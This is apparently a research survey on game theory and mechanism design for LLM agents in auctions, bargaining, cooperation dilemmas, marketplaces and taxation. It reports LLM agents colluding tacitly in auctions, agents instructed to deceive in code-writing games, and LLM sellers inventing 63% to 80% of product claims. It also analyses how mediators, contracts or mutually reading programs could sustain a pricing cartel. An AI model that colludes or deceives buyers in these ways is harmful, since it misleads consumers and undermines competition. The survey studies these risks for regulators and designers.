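Adding LLM agents can also change what the other participants should do. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, a 2026 conference paper, studies common-value auctions, in which an item is worth the same to everyone but each bidder has only a rough estimate of its value. The bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win and pay too much, which economists call the winner's curse. Bidders should therefore bid below their estimates.

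ChatGPT and DeepSeek agents reduced their bids, but not enough when their estimates were high, so they lost money. Seeing the results of earlier auctions reduced the problem. The experiment is only indirect evidence about people, because it used simulated bidders and programs that followed the equilibrium strategy in place of humans.

The equilibrium strategy may no longer be the best reply to LLM agents that bid aggressively. One reason is that a careful bidder beats an aggressive one mainly when the aggressive bidder's estimate is low, which suggests that the item is worth less. Auction organisers who assume that everyone follows the equilibrium could therefore choose poor rules.

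Adding bidders can increase winners' losses in common-value auctions. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), winning GPT-4o agents lost an average of 2.54 with four bidders and 5.55 with seven. But adding bidders can also prevent collusion. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* reports that LLM agents coordinated without communicating in small repeated auctions and returned to competing as the number of bidders grew.

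### A model that nobody uses

A new model can change the outcome even if no one adopts it. Suppose Alice and Bob bargain through AI agents, and a regulator chooses between two sets of rules to minimize the gap between their payoffs. Bob always uses the same model, while Alice can choose between an old model and a new one. The first number in each cell is Alice's payoff.

| | Alice uses the old model | Alice uses the new model |
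|---|---|---|
| Rules 1 | 5, 5 | 6, 2 |
| Rules 2 | 6, 4 | 3, 3 |

Before the new model exists, the regulator chooses Rules 1, and Alice and Bob each get 5. After its release, Alice would use it under Rules 1, which would create a gap of 4 between their payoffs. Under Rules 2 she would keep the old model and the gap would be only 2, so the regulator switches to Rules 2. Alice now gets 6 and Bob gets 4, although nobody uses the new model.

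In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) call this the Poisoned Apple effect. To see how often it might occur, they used records of 80,100 bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games between 13 models, covering 1,320 game configurations. They calculated which models Alice and Bob would choose under each set of rules, and which rules a regulator seeking either fairness or efficiency would prefer. They then added one model at a time and repeated the calculation, making 53,079 comparisons for each type of game and each aim.

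In one bargaining example, Alice's payoff rose from 0.49 to 0.52 and Bob's fell from 0.50 to 0.46 after Gemini 1.5 Pro was released, although neither used the model under the new rules. Releases often moved the two payoffs in opposite directions. Up to about 30% of these cases were Poisoned Apples, depending on the game and the regulator's aim. After 43% to 53% of releases, the regulator's previous rules were no longer the best.

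Allowing the regulator to ban one model made the effect more common. In bargaining games where the regulator wanted fairness, for example, the effect's share rose from 25.0% to 40.6%. The effect became less common again when the regulator could ban many models.

The power to ban can make a Poisoned Apple possible without making outcomes worse than they would be if the regulator had no such power. Suppose an existing third model gives the same payoffs as the new one in the table. If the regulator cannot ban any model, it must use Rules 2 from the start, and the release changes nothing. If it can ban one, it can exclude the third model and use Rules 1, which raises Bob's payoff to 5. When the new model is released, the regulator cannot ban both, so Bob's payoff falls to 4, which is still no lower than it would have been without the power to ban.

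The frequencies are rough estimates for older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The records contain fewer than 20 games on average for each pair of models under each set of rules, yet the calculation treats the average payoffs as exact. In the bargaining example, the regulator changed the rules to get a fairness score of 0.990 instead of 0.976, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

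Keeping the original rules would not have solved the regulator's problem in that example either. Alice would have used Gemini 1.5 Pro and received 0.51, and Bob's payoff would have fallen to 0.40.

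## Rules that make cooperation worth an agent's while

Unlike a competition authority, a company that runs a team of agents usually wants them to cooperate. Training or instructing them to be generous would make them easy to exploit. The company could instead change the rules so that even an agent that cares only about its own payoff does better by cooperating. *CoopEval* compares four such changes: repeating the game, publishing reputations, letting players delegate to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts that move payoffs between them.

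### Four routes to a cooperative equilibrium

In the prisoner's dilemma that *CoopEval* uses, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0.

Repeating the game encourages cooperation because agents can retaliate against a defector in later rounds. If retaliation is permanent, cooperation is worthwhile when the chance of another round is at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5, and in the main experiments it was 0.8. The agents saw only the last three rounds, but even three rounds of punishment lower a defector's expected payoff by 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95, which is more than the one-off gain of 1 from defecting.

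Under the reputation rule, players change partners every round and see records of past behaviour. Suppose everyone starts in good standing and loses it by defecting on a partner in good standing. If players cooperate only with partners in good standing, a defector gains 1 once and loses 1 in every later round, so the threshold is again 0.5. A player who defects on a known cheater stays in good standing. To tell punishment from cheating, players have to know whom their partner defected on and what that opponent had done before. *CoopEval* therefore has two versions of the rule, one that shows only the partner's own past games and one that adds the histories of the partner's earlier opponents.

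A mediator is a third party that follows a published plan to play for anyone who delegates to it. Under the plan that produces cooperation, the mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects for a player who delegates alone. The table shows the payoff of the player choosing the row.

| | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 |
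| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other player delegates too. The players can therefore cooperate without a second round or any trust in each other.

A contract can achieve the same result with payments between players. Suppose each player who cooperates collects 2 from the other. Two cooperators pay each other and still end up with 2 each. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 3 − 2 = 1, and the cooperator gets 0 + 2 = 2. Each player now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Unlike a fine, the contract takes no money out of the game. It takes effect only if everyone signs, and *CoopEval* cites a theoretical result that unilateral promises of payment cannot bring about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

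None of the four rules removes the bad equilibrium, in which everyone defects and refuses to sign anything.

### How the models did

*CoopEval* tested six models in every possible match-up, with three repetitions of each. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, they played three other social dilemmas:

- In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to contribute 1 to a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally.
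- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and the one with the lower price gains at the other's expense.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides whether to share the returns.

The next table shows average payoffs across the four games, where 0% is what players get if everyone defects and 100% is what they get if everyone cooperates.

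| Model | No rule | Repetition | Reputation, partner's games only | Reputation, fuller record | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 62% | 38% | 27% | 86% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 9% | 63% | 28% | 15% | 87% | 106% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 13% | 65% | 20% | 9% | 85% | 114% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 59% | 33% | 28% | 76% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | −13% | 50% | 34% | 26% | 24% | 45% |
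| Qwen3-30B | 9% | 54% | 40% | 32% | 58% | 78% |
| Average | 7% | 59% | 32% | 23% | 70% | 80% |

Contracts and mediation did best, although in theory all four rules can support full cooperation in these games. Repetition came close in the prisoner's dilemma, achieving 77% of the possible gain compared with 83% for mediation and 84% for contracts. In the public goods game, repetition fell to 33%, while contracts reached 88%. With three players, an agent can punish a free-rider only by withholding its contribution, which also hurts the player who did nothing wrong, whereas a contract penalizes only the free-rider.

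The figures are payoffs, not rates of cooperation, so a model can exceed 100% by collecting payments from others, and it can also lose through such payments. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 that each player keeps when nobody contributes, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Claude's payoff varied widely between repetitions, but it shows that a contract can raise the total payoff and still leave one signatory worse off.

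Reputation did worst, and the agents seem to have misused it. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Showing agents a fuller record than the partner's own games, as the theory requires, lowered payoffs further. When agents saw only the partner's own games, their share of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma fell as another round became more likely, even though a longer future should have raised it. The share was 54% when the chance of another round was 0.7, 41% at 0.8 and 32% at 0.9. With the fuller record, there was no clear trend.

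*CoopEval* also simulates what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most. Without any rule, the average payoff fell from 7% of the possible gain to 2%, as cooperative models lost their users. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to at least 99%, because models that exploited or misjudged others earned less, so users left them. The simulation only changes the shares of six fixed models and doesn't include a new model trained to exploit the survivors.

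### When agents write the rules themselves

The agents had to design the mediator or contract themselves. Each agent proposed one, then voted for every proposal it approved of. The game used the proposal with the most votes, breaking ties at random. The agents then decided whether to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract.

Most of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was 80% to 89% in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, and about 22 points lower in the other two games, mainly because of proposals from GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and GPT-5.2. One flawed design, which appears in a sample prompt, cooperates on a player's behalf even when no one else delegates. A player can then earn 3 by staying out and defecting, so delegation breaks down.

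Contracts more often made cooperation worthwhile in the games with simple payments. Cooperation was at least as good as defection against any opponent under 94% of the proposed contracts in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game, where the two players have different roles, was harder. Claude's contracts met the same standard there 83% of the time, and the other models' contracts between 50% and 67%.

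One good proposal is usually enough, because voters can choose it. In most settings, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and players then signed the winning contract even more reliably. Mediation was less successful at the last step, where GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a mediator that would have served them well. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the best choice but still randomised to stay unpredictable.

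### Programs that read each other

Mediation requires a third party that everyone trusts. Players can do without one if each submits a computer program that can read the other's program before choosing. In a program equilibrium, no player can gain by submitting a different program. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Each player then earns 3. A player who submits anything else meets defection and gets at most 1, so cooperation is stable even in a single round.

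Comparing texts is brittle, because renaming one variable would end the cooperation. A more flexible program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate with it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that two such programs can prove that they will both cooperate. In principle, programs that base their actions on each other's code can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. For a long time, however, analysing unfamiliar code was too hard. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament of such programs in which the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

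Language models are much better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

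They then had agents running Kimi K2 write programs for two games, a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and a game in which players move around a grid collecting coins. Taking a coin of either colour earns a point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that player loses two points. Each pair met ten times and could study the opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to do so using deception where it helped.

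The deceptive agents tried the most tricks but did not clearly outperform their opponents, and the cooperative agents limited their losses by writing defensive code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate populations in which successful types spread. In the coin game, the plain payoff-maximisers took over whatever the starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable, so the starting mix determined which type took over.

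It is doubtful that reading code produced the cooperation. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first meeting and much less afterward, and in the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, often variants of tit-for-tat. Ordinary retaliation over ten rounds could explain the cooperation. The simulated populations show which instructions would spread, but they do not establish whether any pair of programs is an equilibrium, because nobody searched for the best program to use against each one.

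### Paying a team for a joint result

When agents work on one task in turn, each may leave the effort to the others. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Contributes!*, designed a reward to prevent this. Each of n agents improves on the work it receives, and an evaluator gives agent i's contribution a score cᵢ. In the version that the proof uses, the agent's reward is

Rᵢ = −ℓᵢ + γ(cᵢ₋₁/B)cᵢ + (ρ/n)C − P·[C < B].

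- **ℓᵢ** is the cost of the agent's effort, such as the text it generates.
- **γ(cᵢ₋₁/B)cᵢ** is a bonus for good work that grows with the previous agent's score. B is the score the team needs to succeed.
- **(ρ/n)C** is an equal share of a reward for the team's result C.
- **P** is a penalty that every agent pays if the team fails.

Liang and colleagues prove that full effort by everyone is the only equilibrium if P is large enough and ρ/n exceeds the marginal cost of effort, even at the highest level of effort. The condition on ρ matters most because it removes the dilemma. In the public goods game above, players held back because a contribution of 1 returned only 0.5 to the giver. If it returned more than 1, each player would contribute out of self-interest. The design therefore solves the problem by raising the reward for results. This requires no extra money when the reward is a number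 in a training program, but an organiser who pays in money would have to fund the increase.

The theorem also doesn't quite describe the system the paper defines. The paper's definition of the reward multiplies an agent's score by itself instead of by the previous agent's score. It also takes C to be the last agent's score, while the proof adds up all the agents' scores. If only the final answer counts, an early agent's effort raises its reward only to the extent that later agents use it. In the paper's numerical example, the first of three agents contributes 0.267 and the other two contribute 1. The example doesn't meet the theorem's penalty condition, and its result doesn't match the theorem's prediction.

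The measured gains were large in one of two tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on general knowledge questions (MMLU) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K), with and without the mechanism.

| Team | Each agent sees | MMLU without | MMLU with | GSM8K without | GSM8K with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Previous answer | 72 | 78 | 79 | 93 |
| Three different models | All earlier answers | 71 | 72 | 77 | 96 |
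| Three copies of Qwen3-8B | Previous answer | 71 | 78 | 77 | 94 |
| Three copies of Qwen3-8B | All earlier answers | 68 | 80 | 74 | 95 |

The MMLU test used only 100 questions, so most of those differences could be due to chance. The gains in mathematics look more reliable, but a single Qwen3-8B scored 92 when its prompt included worked examples. The mechanism mostly made up for what the models lost by working in a chain. The models' ability also limited what the mechanism could do. Moving the smallest model from the middle of the chain to the end cut the MMLU score from 78 to 48.

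Liang and colleagues kept the language models fixed and used the reward to train a small network for each one, which chose settings such as the randomness and maximum length of the model's output. Better settings might have improved the results without any change in the incentive to cooperate. Training the same networks on the final score alone would test this.

### Rewarding honesty without seeing the truth

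An online marketplace needs its sellers to cooperate with buyers by describing products honestly. But each seller gains by adding a false claim, such as "fully waterproof", and the platform usually cannot check it. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM sellers under competitive pressure invented 63% to 80% of the features they added, even when told to be honest. One version of the pressure prompt told them to ignore "generic disclaimers", so these prompts pushed hard against honesty.

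The platform in their simulation sees only the complaint rate

D = d·H + f·(1 − H) + noise,

where H is the harm from false claims, d is the probability that a misled buyer complains, and f is the probability that a satisfied buyer complains by mistake. The platform knows neither H nor which complaints are justified. It lowers the seller's reputation r, a number from 0 to 1 that buyers see as a star rating, by

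c(1 + λr)·max(0, D − τ).

The threshold τ protects honest sellers. In the simulation, the rate of mistaken complaints f is 5% and τ is 7.5%, so an honest seller with the usual number of mistaken complaints loses nothing. If a dishonest seller misleads 30% of buyers and half of those complain, the complaint rate D is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 18.5%, and the seller pays for the 11 percentage points above the threshold. A platform that doesn't know f can estimate it from the sellers with the fewest complaints.

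Yang and colleagues assume that buyers question trusted sellers less, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. To compensate, the factor 1 + λr increases the penalty for each excess complaint against a trusted seller. With λ at about 3.6, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much per excess complaint as one with no reputation. The platform cannot learn the right value of λ from complaints, because it never sees unreported lies.

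Honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty. They kept 91% under a flat penalty on all complaints, and 89% under a version of the formula without the threshold. The penalty also protected buyers from sellers that continued to lie, because a low rating reduced those sellers' sales.

But the penalty alone hardly changed what the sellers wrote. They became more honest only when the system added a note to the prompt after their reputation fell. A version of the note that stayed in the prompt cut the share of invented claims by 57 percentage points for Gemma 3 27B and 62 for Llama 3.3 70B, both open models, and by 17 for GPT-4.1 mini and 34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, both closed. Explaining in every prompt that false claims damage reputation worked less well and left about half of the added claims false.

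Garra's pricing agents had responded to a penalty without being given an explanation. Each agent set only a price, and its record showed what each price earned. A seller whose listing loses sales has to work out which of the listing's many claims caused the loss.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the agents were protecting their sales, not obeying an instruction. This is hard to establish because the note told each agent that its last change was hurting it and that it should reverse the change. Control agents received a note at the same moments that only asked them to review their layout and workflow, and it had no effect. This rules out the possibility that simply prompting the agents to reflect caused the result, but they may still have been obeying the instruction to reverse.

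The penalty was fairly hard to evade. Agents told to keep complaints just below the threshold misjudged it, invented 47% to 77% of their added claims and lost their reputations. A seller that calculated perfectly could stay below the threshold, but in the basic simulation it would mislead only about 2% of buyers. That figure rose to 12.5% when mistaken complaints were four times as common.

### Which of these rules would help a cartel

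The theorem behind *CoopEval* covers any outcome that every player prefers to a Nash equilibrium. For sellers, the monopoly price is such an outcome, and *CoopEval* warns that its methods could support collusion.

A mediator would be the most dangerous addition. Suppose two sellers can delegate to a pricing service that charges 1.925 if both use it and 1.473 if only one does. Each earns 33.7 if both delegate. A seller that leaves faces a rival charging 1.473 and can earn at most 22.3, so delegating is an equilibrium even if the sellers meet only once. Making a seller impatient, which lowered prices in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, would have no effect because the sellers do not rely on future punishment. The service would look like ordinary shared pricing software unless someone examined what it charges when only one seller uses it.

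A contract would keep sellers from undercutting a price of 1.925 if any seller that charged less had to pay its rival more than 7.5, the most it could gain by doing so. Sharing all profits equally would also work, because each seller would then earn the most when total profit was highest. Both arrangements need explicit terms and payments between competitors, which an investigator can look for. Sellers that meet different rivals in different markets could use reputation to punish a known price-cutter, but the models use reputation poorly, which suggests that this is a smaller risk for now.

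Programs that read each other could also support the monopoly price in a single period, if each charges it only when the rival's program does the same. The code would be evidence of this, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out that regulators could inspect it more easily than the reasoning inside a model. A regulator might therefore want sellers to disclose their code to it but not to one another.

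The marketplace penalty gives sellers no such help, because it depends on buyers' reports, not on how sellers treat each other. But it is weaker when many sellers lie together. The platform estimates the normal complaint rate from the sellers with the fewest complaints, which works only while nearly honest sellers remain the largest group. If most sellers invented features, the estimate would rise and the threshold would start to miss their lies. Yang and colleagues leave colluding sellers to future work.

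## Calculating the incentives that lead to a chosen outcome

Researchers chose most of the fines and rules described so far by judgment and then tested them. A designer could instead calculate which incentive leads to a desired outcome. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a rule first and the others respond to it. The designer proposes a rule r, predicts the equilibrium σ* that the agents will reach under it, scores the result and adjusts the rule. In symbols, the designer chooses r to minimise

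L(r, σ*), where σ* is an equilibrium of the game G(r).

The loss L might combine the price that buyers pay with the cost of any subsidies. Predicting σ* is the difficult part, because it requires a model of how the agents behave.

### Promises that may never fall due

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, study a designer that can influence players only by promising payments that depend on what they do, and the players must trust it to pay. It cannot change the game, forbid an action or fine anyone. The paper predicts only that players avoid a strategy if another one is never worse and sometimes better.

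Under these conditions, the cost of securing an outcome z is

k(z) = Σ max [uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(z)],

the sum over players of the most each could gain by departing from z alone. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player gains 2 by defecting on a cooperator, so mutual cooperation costs 4. A promise of 2 to anyone who cooperates is enough. Cooperating then earns 5 against a cooperator, the same as defecting, and 2 instead of 1 against a defector.

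The payment of 4 equals the rise in the players' total payoff from 2 to 6. A fine of 2 on each defection would create the same incentives but cost nothing, because players who cooperate are neither fined nor rewarded.

The formula gives a cost of zero exactly when z is already a Nash equilibrium. In an example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, two agents choose between a fast and a slow service provider, and each provider runs at half speed if both agents use it. The designer wants them to choose different providers and makes the two promises shown in brackets.

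| | Agent 2 uses the fast one | Agent 2 uses the slow one |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 uses the fast one | 3 (+10), 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1 uses the slow one | 4, 6 | 2, 2 (+10) |

Agent 1 now does better with the fast provider whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 does better with the slow one. They choose different providers, so neither promised payment has to be made.

The competitive price in the standard pricing game, 1.473, is also an equilibrium of a single period, so promises could secure it for free. By the demand formula, it would be enough to promise a seller slightly more than 13 for charging that price while its rival charges a different one.

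The promise costs nothing in a single round, but sellers who meet repeatedly could ignore it or turn it into a steady source of income. A seller that left a monopoly-price cartel to collect the promised payment would earn about 50 once, then 22.3 per period under permanent retaliation. Sellers with a δ above about 0.59 could therefore keep the cartel going. If δ were 0.95, the payment would have to exceed about 213 to break the cartel. But if the payment were above about 19, the sellers could take turns charging 1.473 and collecting it, and earn more on average than they would in the cartel.

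### Paying learners to change course

In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) ask whether a mediator can move players to a better equilibrium with payments that shrink over time. They assume the players are no-regret learners, like one of the sellers in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, given what the others did. A no-regret learner's average regret per round tends to zero.

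Suppose two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Hunting hare always earns 0.5, while hunting stag earns 1 if both do it and 0 otherwise. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, and learners that start near the worse hare equilibrium tend to stay there. The mediator pays each hunter a small bonus α for hunting stag, plus 1 if the other hunts hare. Hunting stag then always earns 1 + α, so learners move towards it. Once both hunt stag, the mediator pays each only the bonus.

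A larger bonus α speeds up learning but costs more in every round. If ε is proportional to the players' average regret, they depart from the target in at most about ε/α of rounds, and the average payment is at most about α + ε/α. Setting α = √ε makes both terms of the payment bound equal to √ε. The average regret of common learning programs falls in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, so both the average payment and the departures from the target shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4).

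Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that the total budget must still be able to grow without limit as the game gets longer, because learners may stay at a bad equilibrium whenever the current payments leave it stable.

The guarantee is also slow to take effect. With two players, payoffs between 0 and 1, and a total regret of at most √T each after T rounds, the bound on the average payment is 1.36 after 300 rounds, which is how long many pricing experiments run. It falls to 0.57 after 10,000 rounds and to 0.06 after 100 million. With real learners, the average payment may fall faster, since the researchers did not try to make the bound tight.

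Games with several moves are harder to steer if the mediator sees only the moves players actually make. The average payment then shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/8), and the largest single payment must grow with the length of the game.

This method requires the mediator to know every player's payoffs. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to learn them from behaviour. The designer adjusts the payments to keep the agent's total reward as low as possible, while the agent looks for the action that earns the most. The payments settle where they exactly offset the agent's own preferences. For example, if an agent privately gains 3 from action A and 1 from action B, the payment for B ends up 2 higher than the payment for A.

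Raising the payment for B until the agent switches would not work, because a learner also reacts to past payments. The number of rounds needed grows with the number of combinations of actions. Two sellers with 15 prices each have 225 combinations, and four have 50,625. Once the designer knows the payoffs, it can steer the agents, and it may keep paying them indefinitely if the result is worth the cost.

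### Whether language models are no-regret learners

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and several other models. In each round, the model received the loss each action would have produced in past rounds and chose the probability of taking each action in the next round. Average regret usually fell over time, including in randomly generated games with three and four players.

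GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo did worse in two tests designed to be difficult. In one, the better action alternated in a noisy pattern. In the other, an adversary assigned a loss of 10 to whichever of two actions the model was more likely to choose and 0 to the other. A model that chooses an action with certainty each round loses 10 every round, although one of the two actions would have lost at most 5 per round on average. Park and colleagues could not rule out that regret kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds in these tests.

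Newer models may do better, and developers could train models to have low regret. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) proves that such training can reproduce a known learning rule, but only for a single-layer model.

Pricing agents raise a more basic problem that greater ability would not solve. Regret is measured against the prices rivals actually charged, so it ignores how they would have reacted to a different price. A seller in a monopoly-price cartel could have earned 7.5 more in each period by undercutting a rival that did not react, so its regret grows by at least that much per period for as long as the cartel lasts.

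A successful cartel member is thus not a no-regret learner, so the guarantee does not cover the agents an authority would most want to steer. Patient sellers could ignore a small bonus for competitive pricing, in which case the mediator would pay nothing and have no effect on their prices.

### Learning incentives through an equilibrium solver

In *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) train a neural network to design incentives for a whole class of games. In one example, a father wants his two children to put up a Christmas tree. The tree goes up if both help, and is equally likely to go up or burn down if only one does. The father sees the result but not who helped, so he can pay only for results.

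Suppose helping costs each child 1 and the father promises each of them v if the tree goes up. Helping raises the probability of success by 0.5 whatever the other child does, so helping is worthwhile if 0.5v ≥ 1, or v ≥ 2. This example is easy to solve by hand, but the researchers' games have up to 16 actions per player and 10 possible results.

The method connects two networks:

- The upper network receives a description of the problem. For a contract, this consists of the agents' costs, the probability of each result and its value to the employer. The network's output is a payment to each agent for each result.
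- The lower network, trained beforehand and then frozen, receives the game that these payments create and predicts its equilibrium.

The designer's loss depends on the predicted equilibrium. Because both networks are differentiable, the training program can calculate how a small change in each payment would affect the loss and adjust the upper network accordingly.

Thoma and colleagues use correlated equilibria because Nash equilibria would not work well here, since a small change in payoffs can make one disappear. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal recommends an action to each player, and nobody gains much by departing from it. In the coarse version, players must decide whether to follow the signal before they see the recommendation. The lower network picks the most random of these equilibria, which is unique. This choice makes the calculation possible but leaves the problem of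 equilibrium selection unsolved, because real agents may settle at a different equilibrium.

Besides contracts, the researchers tested taxes that encourage players to spread jobs across machines. They also worked on the reverse problem of finding a game whose equilibrium matches a given target. They then checked the results with an exact solver.

| Task and measure | Equilibrium | Lower network's prediction | Exact solver |
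|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts: employer's gain | Correlated | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| | Coarse | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Scheduling: change in time until the last machine finishes | Correlated | −0.34 | −0.10 |
| | Coarse | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Target: distance from it (lower is better) | Correlated | 0.056 | 0.175 |
| | Coarse | 0.043 | 0.071 |

In every task, the incentives worked less well than the lower network predicted. For contracts with correlated equilibria, four-fifths of the gain disappeared, and nearly half of the contracts left the employer worse off than with no contract. Thoma and colleagues suggest that the upper network had learned to exploit errors in the lower one. A designer who searches hard for the best rule is likely to find rules whose effects the model overestimates.

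When the researchers adjusted each contract further using the exact solver, the average gain rose to 0.29 and 93% of contracts did no harm. However, they tested no LLM agents, so even the exact solver shows only what agents would do at that equilibrium.

### A language model as tax planner

A designer can also predict responses by simulating the agents. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) had a planner model set income taxes for 100 simulated workers, all running on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. Each worker has a fixed skill level drawn from US income data and chooses how many hours to work. In the main setting, workers also have personas, such as a teacher who supports progressive taxes or an entrepreneur who resents them.

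The planner sets the marginal rate, the tax on each extra dollar, in seven income brackets. It can change each rate by up to 20 percentage points per tax year. The revenue is shared equally among the workers. The planner aims to maximise the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by the worker's income so that poorer workers count for more. Utility rises with income after tax and falls with hours worked. In the main setting, it also falls when a worker's persona is dissatisfied with the tax.

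Karten and colleagues compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which gives the best marginal rate at each income as

(1 − G)/(1 − G + a·e).

Here G is the value the planner places on an extra dollar for people above that income, relative to the average person, and a describes the spread of incomes. The elasticity e measures how strongly people's earnings respond to taxes. For example, with G = 0.5 and a = 1.5, the best rate is 62.5% if e is 0.2 but only 25% if e is 1. Because e can change with the tax, the researchers wanted a planner that could learn from the workers' responses.

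In the seven-bracket test, the planner's taxes raised welfare by 93% over the actual US rates, and the schedule labelled "Saez" raised it by 114%. The Saez schedule also did better in a simpler test with three brackets and no personas. The abstract nevertheless describes the planner as improving on Saez solutions.

The comparison is less independent than it looks because both tests started from the planner's own solution. With seven brackets, the researchers could not estimate a single elasticity, so they tried variations on the planner's schedule and kept the best one. With three brackets, they used the formula. The results therefore show how much the planner's solution could be improved, not how the planner compares with an economist working from scratch.

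The planner did better when workers had time to adjust. The next table shows welfare as a percentage of the best value.

| Steps per tax year | Welfare |
|---|---|
| 8 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 90.0% |

Workers took about 120 steps to settle after a tax change, so a planner that acted sooner judged each tax by a temporary response. An authority would have the same problem if it evaluated a fine while pricing agents were still reacting to it. The choice of model also affected welfare, which reached 98.2% when GPT-4o replaced Llama.

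The simulation is weak evidence of how other agents would respond to taxes, because the prompts guide the workers. One example prompt includes the statement that cutting hours lowered the worker's utility, so it needs to work more. An agent given this advice is likely to move towards its best choice, as the theory assumes. The 93% gain also depends on penalties that a language model helped to set for dissatisfied personas.

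### Equilibria over prompts

Many users of LLM agents choose a prompt and leave the individual actions to the model. Zhu (2025), in *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games*, therefore defines an equilibrium as a pair of prompts where neither user can gain by changing only their own prompt. If each user has a finite list of prompts and can choose among them at random, at least one such equilibrium exists.

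A prompt can only produce behaviour that the model is capable of, so against a fixed opponent, a player using the best prompt never gets a higher payoff than the best possible strategy would give, and may get a lower one. Zhu's example is rock-paper-scissors with two prompts per player. Under one pair of prompts, player A chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and player B chooses them with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

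Zhu gives A's expected payoff as about 0.075, but the stated probabilities give exactly zero for this pair and for the other three. Every pair is therefore an equilibrium over prompts. The example still illustrates the general point, because B could earn 0.4 per round by always choosing scissors, but neither of B's prompts produces that strategy.

A regulator could use this approach to work out which instructions sellers will give their agents. Riemer and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 agents charged less when also told to avoid collusion. If each agent's price did not depend on its rival's prompt, a seller would earn slightly more by adding that instruction, whether or not its rival did. Both sellers would therefore add it, although both would earn more if neither did.

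But the prices come from markets in which both agents had the same prompt. An agent told only to maximise profit might charge a different price against a rival told to avoid collusion. Calculating the equilibrium reliably would require testing every pair of prompts and repeating the tests whenever the model changed.

### Models that choose whose opinions to follow

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Active Alignment*, calculate equilibria for models that run social media accounts and compete for attention. Each of M models decides how much weight to give the opinions of each group of people. Its utility is

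β_A·(a·w) − β_I·(wᵀCw) − β_D·(overlap with the other models),

where w is the model's list of weights, a lists the groups' shares of the population, and C measures how much the groups disagree. The platform influences the three coefficients, for example through its ranking of posts. If every group receives some weight, the equilibrium is the same for all models:

w = (2β_I·C + (M − 1)β_D·I)⁻¹(β_A·a − λ1),

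where I is the identity matrix, 1 is a list of ones, and λ makes the weights add up to 1.

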